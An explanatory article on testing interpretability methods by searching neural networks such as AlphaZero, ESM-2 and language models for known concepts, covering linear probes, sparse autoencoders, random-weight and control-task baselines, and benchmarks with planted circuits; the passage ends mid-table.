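# Finding known human concepts inside neural networks as a test of interpretability methods and of what models have learned

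## What does it mean to look for a known concept inside a network?

Neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until their outputs are right. A chess network can learn to choose between moves, and a protein network can learn to predict a missing piece of a molecule, although nobody wrote down rules for either. Training doesn't produce an explanation of how they do it. Interpretability research tries to work out what such networks compute on the way to an answer. One of its tests is to search a trained network for a concept that human experts already understood, such as king safety in chess, the catalytic site of an enzyme, or the vorticity (local spin) of a fluid. Sometimes the search finds an internal quantity that matches the concept, even though nobody taught the network that concept. Researchers offer such a rediscovery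 as evidence that their method interprets the network correctly and that the network's fast, unexplained judgements rest on real structure in its domain.

### Activations and concepts

A network transforms its input in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives from the layer before and passes on a new list of numbers. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. AlphaZero, for example, is a program that DeepMind trained by having it play chess against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes its layout. The input is an 8×8 grid with 119 numbers per square, which encode the current position and the seven before it. It passes through twenty blocks, each treated as one layer in the paper, and each block produces 8×8×256 activations, or 16,384 in all. From the last block's activations,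 the network estimates the game's result and assigns a probability to every possible move.

Reading a network's activations one at a time rarely works, because a single unit often responds strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this difficulty at length. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a set of weights, one per activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single number.

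The other half of the search is the concept. McGrath and colleagues define one as any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. Their simplest example is the bishop pair. A bishop moves diagonally and never leaves the colour of square on which it starts, so a player who still has both bishops can attack squares of both colours. Players count this as an advantage, and the chess engine Stockfish gives credit for it in its scoring. As a function of the position $z^0$, the concept is

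$$c(z^0) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the side to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A known concept is a property of the input that experts defined before anyone studied the network, together with a rule or set of labels that specifies where it holds. Many concepts are matters of degree, such as mobility in chess, which compares how freely each side's pieces can move. Where no precise rule exists, people have to label examples using their own judgement. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used 1,500 positions that experts had chosen as examples of ideas such as the knight outpost. Barez and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including units humans have no words for.

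Anyone can compute the bishop pair from the board, so the information is present in the input from the start, and no later layer can add to it. A layer can, however, put the information into a form that the simple methods used to search for concepts can detect. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image with its pixels scrambled, which contains exactly as much information as the original but is far harder to understand.

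### Starting from labels: the linear probe

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict a known concept. To fit one, McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games from a database of human play, removed duplicate positions, and sampled from the rest. For yes/no concepts they balanced the sample, so that half the positions had the concept and half lacked it. They ran every position through the network, stored the activations $z$ of one layer, and computed the true value $c$ of the concept with ordinary code. The probe for a yes/no concept is then

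$$g(z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b),$$

where $w$ holds one weight per activation, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A graded concept needs no squeezing, and its probe is just $w \cdot z + b$. Fitting means choosing the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(g(z_n)-c_n\bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda\Bigl(\sum_i |w_i| + |b|\Bigr).$$

The left-hand term is the average squared error over the $N$ training positions. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which penalises each weight in proportion to its size. The fit therefore leaves most weights at zero and keeps only those that reduce the error enough to offset their penalty. Without this term, a probe with 16,384 weights could easily fit chance patterns in the training positions.

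The penalty also affects what a good score means, as the bishop pair shows. AlphaZero's input includes a grid of 64 entries for the bishops of the side to move, with a 1 wherever a bishop stands. Adding up the grid counts the bishops, and a player with two of them nearly always has one on each colour (the exception requires promoting a pawn to a bishop). A weighted sum could therefore read the bishop pair almost perfectly from the raw input, but it would need a weight on every square. Weights of 2 apiece add 1.28 to the quantity above at $\lambda = 0.01$, the milder of the settings that McGrath and colleagues used for yes/no concepts. A probe that ignores the board and always answers one half does better, with an error of only 0.25. A sparse probe does well only where a fairly small number of activations already carry the answer. For AlphaZero's bishop pair, that happens most clearly in the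 middle to late layers, late in training, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026).

The score comes from positions that played no part in the fitting. For graded concepts the usual match score is the coefficient of determination,

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g(z_m))^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always answers with the average scores 0, and an $r^2$ of 0.75 means that the squared errors have shrunk to a quarter of what that lazy answer would give. McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy on yes/no concepts in the same spirit, so that guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right on 90% of positions scores 0.8. They kept the probe simple on purpose. A more flexible one might score higher by working out the concept for itself,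 and its score would then say little about AlphaZero.

### Starting without labels: the sparse autoencoder

A probe can only find concepts it has labels for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. An SAE is a second network trained on the activations of the network under study. It represents each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature has a fixed direction in activation space and a strength that varies from input to input.

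Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on networks that predict the moves of chess and Othello games, and they give the standard equations. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into feature strengths $f(x)$, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d.$$

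ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which allows a feature to be fully off. The columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions $d_i$, so the decoder is doing nothing more mysterious than adding up directions, each multiplied by its strength: $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

averaged over many inputs. One term rewards accurate reconstruction and the other charges for active features. Every direction must have length 1. Otherwise training could lower the charge by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to compensate, with no real gain in sparsity.

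The learned set is usually much larger than the list it rewrites. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, worked on a small version of ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences, which computes 320 activations per amino acid at each of its six layers. Their SAEs expand each 320 into 10,240 features. (Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that demonstrably affect a network's behaviour. In the SAE studies it covers every entry in the learned set, whether or not it has any effect.)

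None of these features arrives with a name, and at this point the labels come in after all. Researchers pick a threshold, treat a feature as "on" for inputs where its strength exceeds the threshold, and compare the on/off pattern with the pattern of a known concept. Precision is the share of "on" inputs that have the concept. Recall is the share of inputs with the concept on which the feature is on. F1 combines the two and stays low if either is low:

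$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 test positions have the bishop pair, and an invented feature behaves as shown in the top two rows of this table. The bottom row describes a feature that is always on.

| Feature counts as "on" | Positions where it is on | Of these, with the bishop pair | Precision | Recall | F1 |
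|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 10% of its maximum | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| above 60% of its maximum | 50 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| always | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Raising the threshold makes the feature more often right when it is on, but it then misses most of the bishop pairs. Both groups try several thresholds and keep the one with the best F1. Unlike $r^2$, F1 has no fixed score for a feature that carries no information about the concept. A feature that is always on scores 0.33 here, as the bottom row shows, and would score 0.67 if half the positions had the concept.

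In practice, researchers compare many features with many concepts. Simon and Zou tested 10,240 features, at five thresholds each, against 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the protein database UniProt. That makes about 22 million comparisons per layer, and some will look good by luck. They therefore selected pairs with an F1 above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and counted only those that stayed above 0.5 on another 25,000. Karvonen and colleagues also scored the SAE as a whole. For each concept on their list, they took the best F1 that any feature achieved, then averaged these scores to get a measure they call coverage.

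A feature's F1 score can depend as much on how recall is counted as on the feature itself. One of Simon and Zou's features is on at just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a stretch of protein hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but its recall counted by amino acid is 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead count recall by domain, so a domain counts as found if the feature is on anywhere inside it. This raises the feature's recall and F1 to 1.0. Their rule is reasonable, since the database labels whole domains and the feature is more specific than the label, but it means that F1 scores for protein features are not directly comparable with those for chess features.

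### Decodable is not the same as used

A high match score shows that a concept is decodable, meaning that it can be predicted from the network's activations. It doesn't show that the network uses the information, because activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues point out. For example, the bishop pair might be perfectly decodable from AlphaZero's middle layers even if bishops had no effect on its estimate of who is winning. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a failed probe is poor evidence that a concept is absent, though researchers have often interpreted low scores that way, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

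To test for use, researchers intervene: they change an activation or a feature inside the network, let the remaining layers run, and observe what happens to the output. Barez and colleagues give the two basic operations. Removing a direction $w$ from the activations $h$ means computing

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

after which a probe along $w$ gives the same reading for every input. Amplifying a direction $v$ means adding a multiple of it, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$. If AlphaZero relied on a bishop-pair direction, removing that direction should change its evaluation of positions with a bishop pair and leave most others alone. With an SAE, the researcher sets the strength of one feature by hand and rebuilds the activations from there. Simon and Zou did this with three features that respond to glycine, an amino acid that recurs at every third place in collagen.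 Turning the features up at a single glycine made ESM-2 assign a higher probability to glycine at a hidden position three places further along. An output that does not change is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else as well.

### Why chess, proteins and physics

Nobody has a list of the features that a good method should find in ordinary language, which led Karvonen and colleagues to use board games. Such lists exist for chess. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from the parts of Stockfish's evaluation function and programmed another 116 themselves, and a computer can evaluate all of them on any position. For proteins, Swiss-Prot provides labels for active sites, binding sites, disulfide bonds and many other features. In physics, labels can come from formulas. For example, the vorticity of a simulated fluid can be calculated from its velocity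 at every point, so labeling takes almost no work.

The other attraction is that the networks were not trained on these lists. ESM-2 learned by filling in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, without structural annotations. A network that forecasts a fluid's motion can learn from the flow alone. Karvonen and colleagues' chess network was trained only on the written moves of games, without pictures of the board, but people played those games, and human ideas shaped their moves. AlphaZero is the cleaner case because it learned only from its own games. McGrath and colleagues chose it partly for this reason, since earlier networks with recognisable concepts inside them had learned from human data, sometimes with human categories built into the task.

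In play, AlphaZero combines its network with a tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. During training it ran 800 of these simulations for each move. McGrath and colleagues examined the network without the search because they wanted to study the "intuitive" aspect of chess rather than the truth about a position that long calculation might establish. Intuition in this sense is a judgement that a network gives in a single pass from input to output, without search or stated reasons. Some chess networks always choose their moves without search, including Maia-3, which Litman studied, and the 270-million-parameter network that Lomasov and colleagues studied. A single pass can still involve calculation, and McGrath and colleagues found signs that AlphaZero's layers look at least one move ahead.

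## What can finding a known concept prove, about the method and about the model?

When researchers use a linear probe to find king safety in a chess network, they can draw two conclusions. The first is that the probe deserves trust where nobody knows the answer, because it found something that people already knew was there. The second is that the network's evaluations deserve more trust, because the network contains something that people already knew to be true of chess. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) draws a similar distinction. It uses "interpretability" for how a model gets from input to output, and "explainability" for whether the model's parts correspond to existing scientific knowledge. Explainability depends on interpretability, since nobody can match a component to physics before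 identifying it.

That dependence makes the reasoning circular when one experiment has to support both conclusions. Trusting the probe because it found king safety assumes that the network represents king safety. Experts know that king safety matters in chess, but that doesn't show that this network learned it, which is what the probe was supposed to establish. And if we trust the network because it contains king safety, we are assuming that the probe reads it correctly.

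The sociologist Harry Collins described the same loop in laboratory science and called it the experimenters' regress. Franklin (1999) summarises it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress*: a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct outcome.

A match can occur in any of four situations, defined by whether the method is sound and whether the concept is present. A method is sound if its matches depend on what the network has learned, and a concept is present if the network has learned it.

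| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound method** | The match is correct, and both conclusions are true. | The match is a rare error. The method is still good, but the model gets credit for something it lacks. |
| **Unsound method** | The match is right by luck. The conclusion about the model is true and the one about the method is false. | Both conclusions are false. |

The bottom-left case is the hardest to notice because what the researchers believe about the network is correct. The harm comes later, when they use the same method to look for concepts nobody has named.

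### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that the concept is present with probability 0.8 and that the method is sound with probability 0.5, independently of each other. A sound method reports a match for 90% of present concepts and 10% of absent ones. An unsound method reports a match 60% of the time, whatever the network contains. (All of these numbers are made up.) The chance of a match with a sound method is then

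$$P(\text{match} \mid \text{sound}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74,$$

and with an unsound method it is 0.60. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the method is sound once a match has appeared:

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.74}{0.5 \times 0.74 + 0.5 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.37}{0.67} \approx 0.55.$$

One successful rediscovery raised trust in the method only from 0.50 to 0.55, because an unsound method would have produced the same result almost as often. It raised the probability that the concept is present from an already high 0.80 to 0.90. Without a match, trust in the method would have fallen to 0.39 and the probability of the concept to 0.61, so a failure would also have left it unclear whether the method was unsound or the concept was absent.

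Now suppose that the researchers add controls, for instance by rejecting any method that also "finds" the concept in a network with shuffled weights, and that this cuts the unsound rate from 60% to 10%. The same match now gives

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.37}{0.37 + 0.5 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.37}{0.42} \approx 0.88.$$

The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

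| Before the test | Method sound, after a match | Concept present, after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 80% likely, unsound rate 60% | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Concept 80% likely, unsound rate 10% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Concept certain, unsound rate 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Concept 50% likely, unsound rate 60% | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Concept 50% likely, unsound rate 10% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Being certain that the concept is present strengthens a test of the method much less than good controls do. In the fourth row, a match lowers trust in the method from 0.50 to 0.45, because a sound method would report a match only half the time there and an unsound one would do so more often. So without controls, a test of the method needs a concept that is almost certainly in the network, even though a test of the model is more informative when the concept's presence is in doubt.

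### Many matches from one method

Papers in this field usually report matches for dozens or hundreds of concepts, but the extra matches add less evidence than their number suggests, because the same flaws in a method can affect all of them. A probe flexible enough to compute king safety on its own can probably compute mobility and pawn structure too. If an unsound method's results were independent of one another, ten matches out of ten would raise trust in the method from 0.50 to 0.89 in the first version of the example, but shared flaws make the increase smaller.

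Suppose, as an extreme case, that an unsound method has a 60% chance of matching all ten concepts on the list and otherwise matches none. A sound method should find no match for some of the concepts. If each concept is present independently, a sound method matches all ten with a probability of $0.74^{10}$, or about 0.05. Ten matches would therefore lower the probability that the method is sound to 0.08. The drop would be smaller in practice because real concepts tend to be present together, but users should still be suspicious of a method that finds every concept on the list.

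Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, proved a result of this kind for scientific instruments in general. Their instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability $r$, or a randomiser that gives positive reports at a fixed rate $a$. It tests several consequences of one hypothesis. Each consequence holds with probability $p$ if the hypothesis is true and with a lower probability $q$ if it is false. A second positive report, about a different consequence, raises confidence in the hypothesis only if

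$$r\,p\,q + (1-r)\,a\,(p+q-a) > 0.$$

The condition fails when the instrument is probably unreliable, an unreliable instrument would nearly always give positive results, and the consequences are unlikely even if the hypothesis is true. The second success then mostly suggests that the instrument is unreliable. For a chess network, the hypothesis might be that it has learned the game in broadly human terms, and two consequences would be that it contains the concepts of king safety and mobility.

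The obvious remedy is to use a second method with different weaknesses. Bovens and Hartmann found that this is usually but not always better than using the first method again. If an unreliable instrument rarely gives positives, repeated positives from a single instrument are good evidence that it works, which is another reason to put controls first. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that the usual preference for varied evidence returns if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random. Bias seems the better description of a bad probe. But *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that in both models an unreliable instrument gives no relevant information. A bad probe is seldom that useless, since it may respond to something that usually accompanies king safety, such as the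 number of pieces near the king. Finding king safety with both a probe and an SAE is stronger evidence than finding a second concept with the probe alone, although the two methods often share labels and test positions, in which case they are not fully independent.

### What chess and biology add

McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero as a hard case because it learned without human games and, unlike the earlier examples, played at a superhuman level. If human concepts turned up there, they would probably turn up in other networks too, and the team did find many of them in AlphaZero.

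The argument supports the conclusion about the model more than the one about the method. It rules out the possibility that the network merely copied human ideas from human games, which makes a match more interesting. But a case is hard because the concept might well be absent, and in such a case (the fourth row of the table) a match without controls is no evidence for the method. McGrath and colleagues did run controls. The part of the argument that relies on superhuman play is also weaker than it looks, because AlphaZero reaches that level with search, and they probed the network without it.

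Biology is useful here mainly for testing interpretability methods. When a researcher finds what looks like a mechanism in a language model, there is often no outside fact to check it against. For a network trained on gene activity, there are decades of laboratory records of which genes act together and what happens when one is switched off. It helps that nobody compiled these records to make an interpretability method look good. But the records describe cells, not the network, so even when a feature matches a real pathway, the network may make its predictions some other way.

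### Networks whose contents are known in advance

One way to avoid this circularity is to build a network and choose what goes into it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) does this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and layers that process each position separately. Tracr is a compiler that takes a short program in a language called RASP and, without any training, works out weights that make a transformer run it.

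Their main example computes the share of letters so far that are x. For the input "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each position as x or not x, and a later attention layer averages the marks. Each quantity has a direction in activation space that nothing else uses. If someone uses an interpretability method and claims to have found the "is this an x?" variable, anyone can check the claim against the program.

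Researchers know which concepts they put into a network like this and which they left out, so they can test whether a method finds the former and doesn't find the latter. In the invented example, a match on a planted concept followed by no match on a missing one would raise trust in the method from 0.50 to 0.77, even if an unsound method still reports a match 60% of the time, provided that its two results are independent.

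The drawback is that compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and that no two of its features overlap. In trained networks, features are thought to share dimensions (superposition), and the main purpose of an SAE is to separate them. A method could therefore do well on Tracr networks but fail on harder ones.

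InterpBench therefore trains ordinary-looking transformers to follow a known program. Gupta and colleagues assign each step of the program to a component of the network. During training, they repeatedly run the network on one input while giving a component the activations it would have had on another, and they penalise the network unless its output changes exactly as the program's would. A network trained only this way could still do part of a step, such as computing $3x+2$, in components that were never assigned one. To prevent this, they also swap activations in the unassigned components and penalise any change in the output. The collection has 86 networks, 59 of them based on programs from *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024).

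Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare methods for finding circuits, the subsets of a network's components that perform particular tasks. ACDC clearly beat node subnetwork probing. Earlier work on ordinary networks had not settled which was better. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a successor in which AI agents are given the circuit and have to explain what each part does. The successor covers 84 circuits with 163 labelled components, and the correct answers come from the original programs.

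Known circuits can also expose faults in the scores used to judge methods. The usual score for a proposed circuit, called faithfulness, measures how closely the network's output resembles the original when the signals from everything outside the circuit are replaced. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared known circuits with altered ones of the same size. On one InterpBench task, with zeros as the replacement signals, the worse, altered circuit scored higher than the known one in 72% of comparisons. These higher-scoring circuits agreed with the full network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average. When the replacement signals came from other inputs, the rate of wrong rankings on that task was 1%. In ordinary language models, however, the worse of two circuits scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs produced by real search methods, even with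 replacement signals from other inputs. Testing a method on a known circuit is therefore not enough if the score can rank a wrong circuit above it.

### The board-game benchmark

The SAE benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues built uses chess and Othello networks, which fall between networks with planted concepts and natural ones. Nobody planted a representation of the board in these networks, but there is strong independent reason to think they have one. The chess network is given only a list of moves, yet it outputs a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be very hard without keeping track of the pieces.

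They measured both coverage, which is the average best F1 over a list of concepts, and reconstruction. For reconstruction, they found features that were at least 95% precise for some piece on some square in 1,000 games, used those features to fill in the boards of another 1,000 games, and scored the result by F1. The best scores for piece positions were as follows.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
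|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The top and bottom rows provide much of the ground truth that planting a concept provides in a compiled network. The random network shows what an SAE scores when there is no learned board to find. The linear probe shows that piece positions are almost perfectly decodable from the trained network, so the SAE's shortfall comes from the SAE rather than the network. Some of the gap in coverage may be less serious than it looks, because a feature for a common arrangement of several pieces scores badly as a detector for any one of them.

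The benchmark also revealed differences that older measures missed. SAEs with 8,192 features were better at recovering the state of the board than SAEs with 4,096, but no better on standard measures of how well they preserve the network's activations and predictions.

### Does success carry over?

Most of the interest in these methods is in using them on language models, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure whether their results apply beyond the two games. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) raises the same doubt about Tracr. Physicists have faced this problem with new instruments, and calibration is a standard way to validate them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*. Before trusting a new spectrometer on an unknown substance, physicists check that it reproduces an established spectrum.

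But calibration assumes that the test signal resembles the real one. *Changing Order* (Collins, 1985) discusses Joseph Weber, who used large metal bars to detect what he reported as gravitational waves. Other physicists could not confirm his results. Those physicists calibrated such bars with electrostatic pulses, but Collins argues that this need not have settled the dispute, because Weber could have denied that a pulse acts on a bar as a gravitational wave does. Similarly, a planted network may not resemble the networks that the method is meant to study.

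When a method is tested on artificial data, failure is more likely than success to carry over to real models. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations by adding up known feature directions, using 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some features occur only together with others, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". SAEs assume that activations are sums of directions, which is true of this data by design, so an SAE design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real language model. None of the designs they tried recovered the features perfectly. They also give some evidence that the comparison is fair, since several patterns already seen in language models reappeared. For example, the SAEs whose features best matched the true ones were again poor at reconstructing activations. This supports using the benchmark to compare designs, but not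 to estimate what share of a language model's features an SAE finds.

That share could be low. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of SAE on the result. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered respectable, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which switches on a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none, so the features were recoverable in at least that version.

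Tests against labelled concepts appear to be a fairly good way to rank SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six standard measures and found that scores on two of them could get worse as an SAE was trained. The most reliable measure was a form of sparse probing, which tests how well a few SAE features predict known properties of a text, across 113 labelled datasets. The absolute score is less informative. On a related sparse-probing test, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some of their parts frozen at random values scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

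It is harder to check whether a method that finds known concepts will also find unknown ones, because there is no list of unknown concepts to check against. The features that Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs did recover were almost all among the most common. If people also tend to name the common and conspicuous properties of a domain first, known concepts are easier to find than the rest, and success on them will overstate how well a method finds unknown ones. Researchers could test part of this by tuning a method on half of their list of known concepts and scoring it on the other half, but the second half would still contain only concepts that people had managed to name.

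## How can a match appear when the network has not learned the concept, or does not use it?

False matches have different causes, which the invented example in the last section combined into a single rate. A control that catches one cause can miss another. For example, shuffling a network's weights doesn't reveal that a feature matches king safety only because it counts the pieces near the king. A match can also correctly identify information that the network contains but never uses.

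### The answer was already in the input

No layer can add to what the input already reveals about a concept, which information theory expresses as the data processing inequality,

$$I(c; z) \le I(c; x),$$

where $I(c; x)$ measures how much the input $x$ reveals about the concept $c$, and $z$ stands for the layer's activations.

Opposite-side castling shows how a layer can still make information easier for a linear probe to read. Castling moves a player's king towards the kingside or the queenside, and players whose kings end up on opposite sides often attack each other. For positions in which both players have castled, let $a = 1$ if White castled kingside and $b = 1$ if Black did, with 0 for the queenside. The concept $c$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ predicts $c$ better than a constant guess of one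 half, so a linear probe scores an $r^2$ of 0. Suppose one unit in a layer computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only if both players castled kingside. Then $c = a + b - 2h$ in all four cases, so a linear probe on $a$, $b$ and $h$ scores 1. The unit adds no information beyond $a$ and $b$, but it computes the nonlinear part of $c$, which a linear probe cannot do.

The remedy is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw input and report both scores. If the scores are equal, the match is no evidence that the network did anything. If the probe on the activations scores higher, the layers have made the concept easier for that kind of probe to read. The comparison can still mislead if the probe on the raw input scores lower only because of a sparsity penalty, as with the bishop pair.

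### The probe learned the concept itself

A flexible enough probe could compute opposite-side castling from $a$ and $b$ itself, even if no layer of the network computes it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this danger. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They also trained probes on a control task, which assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random and kept that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn this task only by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

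| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large flexible probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the meaningless one, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. In a second experiment, the probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on an arbitrary rule (93.0%) than on the grammar (92.3%).

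Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer had this small lead because word identity is easier for a probe to recover from that layer.

Later work disputed what a control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real tags depend on context and random ones don't. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task, as the paper describes it, the word always has the same tag, so the best probe simply memorises the tag for each word. A probe could therefore be bad at memorising and still good at working out a concept from context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption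 that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. This objection is fair, because activations do encode which word is present, and the random tag depends on nothing else. The paper's own probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

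Control tasks also need a recurring feature to which random labels can be attached. Words recur, but chess positions rarely repeat after the opening, so a chess version would have to attach its labels to something like the king's square. Low selectivity is best read as a warning that the probe is too powerful for its score to mean much, while high selectivity rules out little besides memorisation.

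### An untrained network gives the same match

A simple probe may do better on a network's activations than on the raw input even if training contributed nothing. In the castling example, almost any ReLU unit that is on for some of the four combinations and off for others would make the concept perfectly readable, even if it didn't compute exactly $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, and random weights produce many such units. The control is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same layout and random weights, as Simon and Zou did by shuffling the weights of their protein network.

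*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. A probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted better than chance whether a review was favourable. A random network still passes on a scrambled version of the words, and words like "awful" predict the verdict, so chance is the wrong standard of comparison. The paper recommends comparing against several randomised networks instead. With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. Randomising only one block, or using a partly trained copy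 of the network, helps to locate where and when the match arose.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to SAEs on language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, another language model wrote a description based on the texts that activated the feature most strongly. It then used the description to judge which highlighted words in further texts had activated the feature. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The gap was clear in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones. When the researchers fed a trained model new random numbers each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent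 input, the scores fell almost to chance.

So the scores depended more on consistent words than on training. Features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these broader features still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have learned something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

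The board-game benchmark gave the opposite result, with SAEs scoring far lower on the random networks than on the trained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because words are rare and already correspond to meanings, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. It probably matters at least as much that Karvonen and colleagues scored features against facts about the board, because a list of moves doesn't state where the pieces are. A random network can't work out the position from the moves, although it can preserve information about which word it was given. A random-network control is therefore most informative for concepts that have to be computed from the input.

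Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They trained ordinary SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, the encoder weights stayed fixed at random values, so chance largely determined when each feature was on. The third was the least restricted: the feature directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives results for one type of SAE at layer 12. "Causal editing" tests whether swapping feature strengths changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

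| SAE | Variation reproduced | Predicting a concept from one feature | From five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
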